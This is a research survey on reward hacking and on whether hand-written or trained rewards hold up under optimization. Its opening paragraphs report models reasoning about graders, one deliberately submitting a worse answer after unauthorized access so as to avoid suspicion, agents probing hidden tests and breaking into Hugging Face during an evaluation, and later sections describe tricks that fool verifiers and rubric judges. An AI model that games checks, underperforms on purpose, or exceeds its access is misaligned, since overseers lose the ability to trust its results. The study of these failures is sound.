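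Researchers have also found signs of reward-seeking outside such controlled comparisons. Højmark and colleagues report that in their tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. They also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. This shows a concern with being caught, which a model could have whatever its reason for wanting to pass.

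Some evidence comes from models' internal activity. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's researchers found an internal representation of the grader, and suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The model was therefore using information about the grader to earn reward, rather than relying only on habits that involve no concept of a grader. But it may have used this information because reward was its goal or because the information helped it work out what the task required.

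Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in its production training as evidence that training on overt cheating makes models behave worse in unrelated situations, possibly because the models learn to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task. They add that "inoculation prompting", which narrows the difference between what the designers ask for and what they reward, partly prevents this. This spread suggests that the models learned something broader than a few tricks, but it might be a general willingness to break rules instead of a desire for reward. Testing whether the bad behaviour changes with the model's beliefs about the grader would help distinguish the two.

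Cheating can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard setup, and the cheating included attempts to learn about a task's hidden tests. These attempts show that the model had learned to exploit scorers and could do so in new situations. They don't show whether it looked for information about hidden tests to get a higher score or merely because it had learned to look for such information.

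In August 2026, METR reported on an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. METR found that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less by looking for the answers. A model that pursues its score might behave this way, but so might one that has learned in training to investigate the scorer whenever it is stuck. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could run the agents in a contained copy of the evaluation and convince them that nobody would record a score. If the agents still investigated the scorer, habit would be the better explanation. If they lost interest, that would suggest they had been pursuing the score.

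## Whether hand-written or trained rewards hold up better under optimization

Training reinforces whatever behavior the reward function scores highly, including behavior it scores highly by mistake, even if the model has no desire for reward. So the choice between writing the reward function by hand and training it on human judgments depends partly on which kind stays accurate when a model is optimized against it. Researchers have measured this for both kinds, mostly with language models.

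### Fitting a reward function to human comparisons

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argued for training the reward function. They noted that games come with a score, but tasks like answering emails and running a business don't. Engineers often use simple formulas instead, such as BLEU, which rates a machine translation by its resemblance to a human one. These formulas give degenerate results when a program optimizes them directly.

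Leike and colleagues proposed training a network on a user's feedback about the agent's behaviour, so that the network learns to score behaviour as the user would. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on these scores. Both kinds of training run at the same time, so the user can also judge new behaviour as the agent develops it.

They assumed first that a network can learn what the user wants accurately enough. Most people learn this about each other, and networks have learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between a cat and a dog, from labelled examples. They also assumed that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it, as when someone who can't cook can tell that the soup is too salty. This second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can be as hard as finding it, but they think that asking the agent to explain its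 answer makes judging easier again.

If both assumptions hold, the user doesn't have to rate every one of the agent's attempts or know how to do the task. Developers can also examine the reward function separately from the behaviour it produces. Leike and colleagues argue that a suitable reward function must exist whenever good behaviour is possible, but its existence doesn't guarantee that feedback will lead to it. They present their proposal as a research direction, not a plan that would succeed if carried out.

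The usual way to collect feedback is to show people two answers and ask which is better, since most people find this easier than giving consistent marks. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, connects their choices to scores. If the network gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the model puts the probability that a person prefers A at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

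Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the network assigns to the answer the person chose. Suppose the network scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.5, but the person prefers A. The network assigned A a probability of 0.27, so the loss is 1.31, and the update raises A's score and lowers B's. If the new scores are 1.2 and 0.8, the probability rises to 0.60 and the loss falls to 0.51.

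Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to both would change nothing. The difference reflects how consistently people choose A. If 73% of people prefer A, the best-fitting difference is 1, whether they think A is slightly better or far better.

### How true quality falls while the score rises

A network that predicts people's choices well on ordinary answers may do badly on the unusual answers that an optimizer finds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this effect carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge the many answers they needed to score would have cost too much, so they used a trained reward function with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its "gold" scores as the true quality of the answers.

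They used the gold scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward functions, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the draft the proxy scores highest out of $n$.

At first, the proxy score and the gold score rose together. Later, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimization. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started. With $d$ as its square root, these formulas fitted the gold score $R$ well:

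$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ determines the early gains and $\beta$ determines how quickly they turn into losses. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$. The gold score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which takes about 150 drafts. At $d = 4$, or about 24 million drafts, the score is back to zero, and the chosen answer is no better than the model's first attempt.

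Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimization. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues also tried a common safeguard, penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early and didn't produce better answers at any given distance from that point, though they warn that this may depend on the settings.

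In Gao and colleagues' experiment, errors in the proxy reward model led to overoptimization with both best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning, even though best-of-$n$ uses the reward model when choosing an answer and reinforcement learning uses it only during training. The two methods looked fairly similar at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score.

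Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to extremal Goodhart, the failure of a proxy outside its usual range. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Ordinary noise in the proxy's score would not explain the fall, because with noise alone, true quality would still rise under harder optimization.

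The gold scores are not human judgments, so the experiment does not cover cases where people themselves prefer an answer that only looks good. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

They found no simple formula for the effect of more data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They took gold scores from a reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score it could reach with up to 8,192 drafts. This score rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

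Growth is so slow that, if the curve continues, repeating the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, which would lower the figure to 150 million. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit for a simplified case, in which the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The gain in true quality over the original model is then at most

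$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit and may do harm. The limit applies to every way of using the comparisons, so a better training method wouldn't get around it. But Aouad and colleagues tested neither human labels nor a model trained by reinforcement learning.

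### Rewards from exact answers and unit tests

For some tasks, a program can check the result without any model of human preferences. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a piece of code gives the right output. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and call the checking program a verifier.

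*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train a model to reason. The reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, with equal weights. To earn the accuracy reward on a maths problem, the model had to put the correct answer in a box where a program could find it. DeepSeek used written rules because they gave precise feedback. It avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning".

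DeepSeek did add trained preference rewards for helpfulness and safety in the last stage of R1's training, while keeping rule-based rewards for reasoning, according to a later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The survey's explanation is that the earlier stages had by then made the model's reasoning robust enough. Another, simpler reason is that helpfulness has no answer key to check responses against.

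### Rules and models as checkers of mathematics

DeepSeek reported an observation from its own training, not a controlled comparison. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran one for mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They first tested three popular rule-based verifiers on answers from a strong reasoning model, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. Those verdicts agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. At least about 99% of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules rejected an average of 14% of the correct answers.

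Many of these rejections were due to notation. One answer gave an angle as 45° when the key had π/4, and the rules marked it wrong. On general science questions, where answers take more varied forms, the rules rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers. They also rejected more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones, apparently because strong models solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

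Huang and colleagues don't say what share of wrong answers the verifiers accepted. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give both error rates for a comparison by Cai and others on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems:

| Verifier | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model | 16.2% | 33.6% |

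The language model did worse on both counts, but such models can still recognize correct answers that the rules miss. Huang and colleagues therefore had a language model give a second opinion whenever the rules rejected an answer. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different verifiers and tested it on six sets of maths problems:

| What checked the answers | Best average score | Did the reward stay in line with GPT-4o's verdicts? |
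|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 55.0 | Yes |
| Rules, then an off-the-shelf language model | 57.3 | Yes |
| Rules, then the same language model after training to check answers | 55.6 | No, it diverged after about 450 rounds |

Before reinforcement learning, the trained checker was more accurate than the off-the-shelf one. On answers the rules had rejected, it accepted 62% of the correct ones, compared with 49%, and a larger share of the answers it approved were correct. But during reinforcement learning, the model learned to get the trained checker's approval with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish. The model's reward rose sharply while its real performance collapsed. A test on fixed answers could not have predicted this, because ordinary models don't answer maths problems this way.

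Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of trick on a range of checkers. One checker accepted 77.9% of wrong answers that came with a certain kind of explanation. The off-the-shelf checker accepted about 24% of answers that were just empty symbols, even though nothing had gone wrong when they trained a model with it. They suspect the model was too weak to find the trick. If so, the good result in the second row may not hold for a stronger model.

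xVerify, a trained checker that gives only a verdict, did much better. Most of the vulnerable checkers write out some reasoning first, and a misleading answer can steer that reasoning. In the main tests, each trick fooled xVerify's larger version at most 1.1% of the time. When Huang and colleagues used it in training, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts to the end. This is only one training run, but it is evidence against the idea that every trained reward function fails under heavy optimization.

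Rules have the advantage mainly where answers are simple. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based verifier matters much more when the answers to training problems are harder to check. Even for simple answers, the accuracy of rules depends heavily on how programmers set them up. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used verifiers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of the same answers, all mathematically identical to the answer key.

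### Errors that training can exploit

The number of errors a verifier makes tells us less than one might expect about what training will do. Suppose its errors are random. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers it accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers it rejects. The average reward for a correct answer then exceeds that for a wrong one by

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

In Cai's comparison, $J$ is the difference between the average rewards for correct and wrong answers. It is about 0.90 for the written rules and 0.50 for the language model, which gives correct answers 0.84 on average and wrong ones 0.34. Correct answers still earn more, so a model trained on these rewards should learn to give them, but more slowly. Lv and others found that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 5% to 72% on MATH-500 even when they reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% when all the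 rewards were right. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

Systematic errors can do far more damage. Egashira and others built a checker for arithmetic problems that accepted wrong answers if they had a particular feature. When the feature was the word "python", the model's first-try success rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. When the feature was opening with "Certainly", the rate got stuck at 64.3%. When the checker accepted wrong answers with the feature only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

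Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage from a reward error depends mostly on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. This helps explain DeepSeek's preference for rules. When a rule rejects a correct answer, the model misses a reward, which slows learning and may lower its final performance. If a checker accepts a brace as a correct answer, however, the model learns to write braces.

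But some hand-written rules also accept wrong answers. One maths verifier accepted any answer that was off by one if the correct number was 10,000 or more. Helff and others studied logic puzzles in which a model had to find a general rule for classifying examples, but the checker tested only whether the classifications were right. After training, one model listed the classifications instead of giving a general rule on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. By contrast, one trained reward model accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. What a checker tests therefore seems to matter more than whether it is hand-written or trained.

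Trained checkers may also get worse as the model they check gets better. Zhou and others tested a language model that judged solutions without an answer key. It caught 68% of wrong solutions from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones, presumably because the strong models' mistakes were more convincing. A rule that compares the final number with an answer key isn't affected by how convincing the reasoning is.

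Developers can combine an exploitable checker with a more reliable one. In Egashira's experiments, using a perfectly accurate checker on every tenth step was enough to get the model past the point where it had been stuck. Preventing a complete collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. Checking accurately that often would be hard for tasks that only people can judge.

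Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Shao and others found that even random rewards raised the score of one Qwen model on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while models from other families gained little or got worse. One proposed explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the problems. A higher score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a reward was accurate. The runs in which the reward rose while accuracy collapsed are more convincing, because familiarity with the problems can't explain them.

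### Flawed tests in programming benchmarks

Unit tests are harder to get right than answer keys, because a program can go wrong in many more ways than a number. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems that human reviewers had already screened. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It also judged that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, were broken.

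OpenAI's figure of 59.4% covers only problems that models kept failing, where tests that reject correct solutions should be more common than in SWE-bench Verified as a whole. But even if all the other problems were sound, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, would have flawed tests. Auditing failed problems is also likely to miss tests that accept wrong solutions, because those problems would look solved. Rajan, whose work appears in Gupta and Joshi's survey, searched for such tests directly, using an automated attacker that found an incorrect solution that passed the tests on 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified problems.

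Both benchmarks are used to measure what models can do, not to train them, so the audits show how often tests go wrong even after careful review but not what would happen to a model trained on those tests. Rajan's attacker also succeeded on at least 25% of the tasks it tried in R2E-Gym, an environment developers use for training. But such gaps don't always cause harm. In an experiment by Zhang, loose tests raised the training reward by about 8 points without affecting the model's accuracy on new problems, and the wrongly accepted solutions didn't become more common over 800 steps.

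When Rajan had language models repair the tests by writing better ones, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Adding a step that ran each repair and checked the result fixed 9 of 11 faulty tasks, for a total of $3.60. But better tests don't help if a model can overwrite them with code that always reports success, which *Reward Function Design* gives as an example of reward hacking.

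### Rubrics scored by a language model

Many useful tasks have no answer key or set of tests. For these, developers increasingly combine written and trained rewards in a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model applies to each answer. A rubric for medical advice might give three points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance and one for asking about allergies. If the model marks only the first criterion as met, the reward is 3 out of 4, or 0.75.

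A rubric can fail because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the list leaves out something important. Mahmoud and others separated these errors by training models on medical rubrics with a weak judge and a strong one. With the weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. This didn't happen with the strong judge. But when other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they still preferred the original, untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the questions. Training had taught the model to satisfy the list, apparently at the expense of things the list left out.

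As with mathematics, a judge's weakness does harm only if the model learns to exploit it. Wang and others gave judges eight artificial biases and found that models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps. Liu and others found that judges that reason before deciding were harder to fool in obvious ways, but the model learned to write answers that fooled both them and the "gold" judge the researchers used to measure true quality. A rubric has the advantage that people can read and correct it. In one comparison, a checklist judge was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard test but produced better models when used for training.

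### Measured signals and user feedback

David Silver, first author of the AlphaZero paper, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed a different mixture in their 2025 book chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world, such as profits, exam results or energy use. A network would choose and combine these signals to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might calculate a reward from heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would also say how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network, so a small amount of human judgment could guide a large amount of learning.

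Byrnes argued in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that each of the plan's measured signals has its own loopholes. An agent rewarded for the user's steps could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise all day. An agent rewarded for the user's Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner.

Silver addressed this kind of worry in a podcast, saying that if a system started filling the world with paperclips, people would become distressed and their feedback would lead it to choose a different combination of signals. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would need an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replied that the feedback is one more signal the agent can control. He argued that a clever way of choosing among combinations of signals doesn't help if every available combination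 leads to dangerous behaviour.

Byrnes's argument is strongest for an agent capable enough to control its users. With a weaker agent, feedback can work much as Silver describes, because the user can see the step counter on the paint shaker and complain. The proposal therefore depends on people noticing each problem while they can still correct it, and on the agent not interfering with the feedback that adjusts its reward. Rewarding only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour, could limit the danger. Byrnes thinks this would help but would sacrifice the long-term planning that makes such agents attractive.

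A commenter on the post suggested that developers might have to solve reward hacking anyway to build very capable systems. Byrnes expected that the usual cycle of testing an agent and adjusting its reward would keep working for language models like OpenAI's o3. He thought o3's dishonesty was a minor training problem that companies would soon fix, and that the cycle would fail only with agents that could foresee a correction and plan around it. But the cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol about a year later suggests that even this problem is hard to fix.
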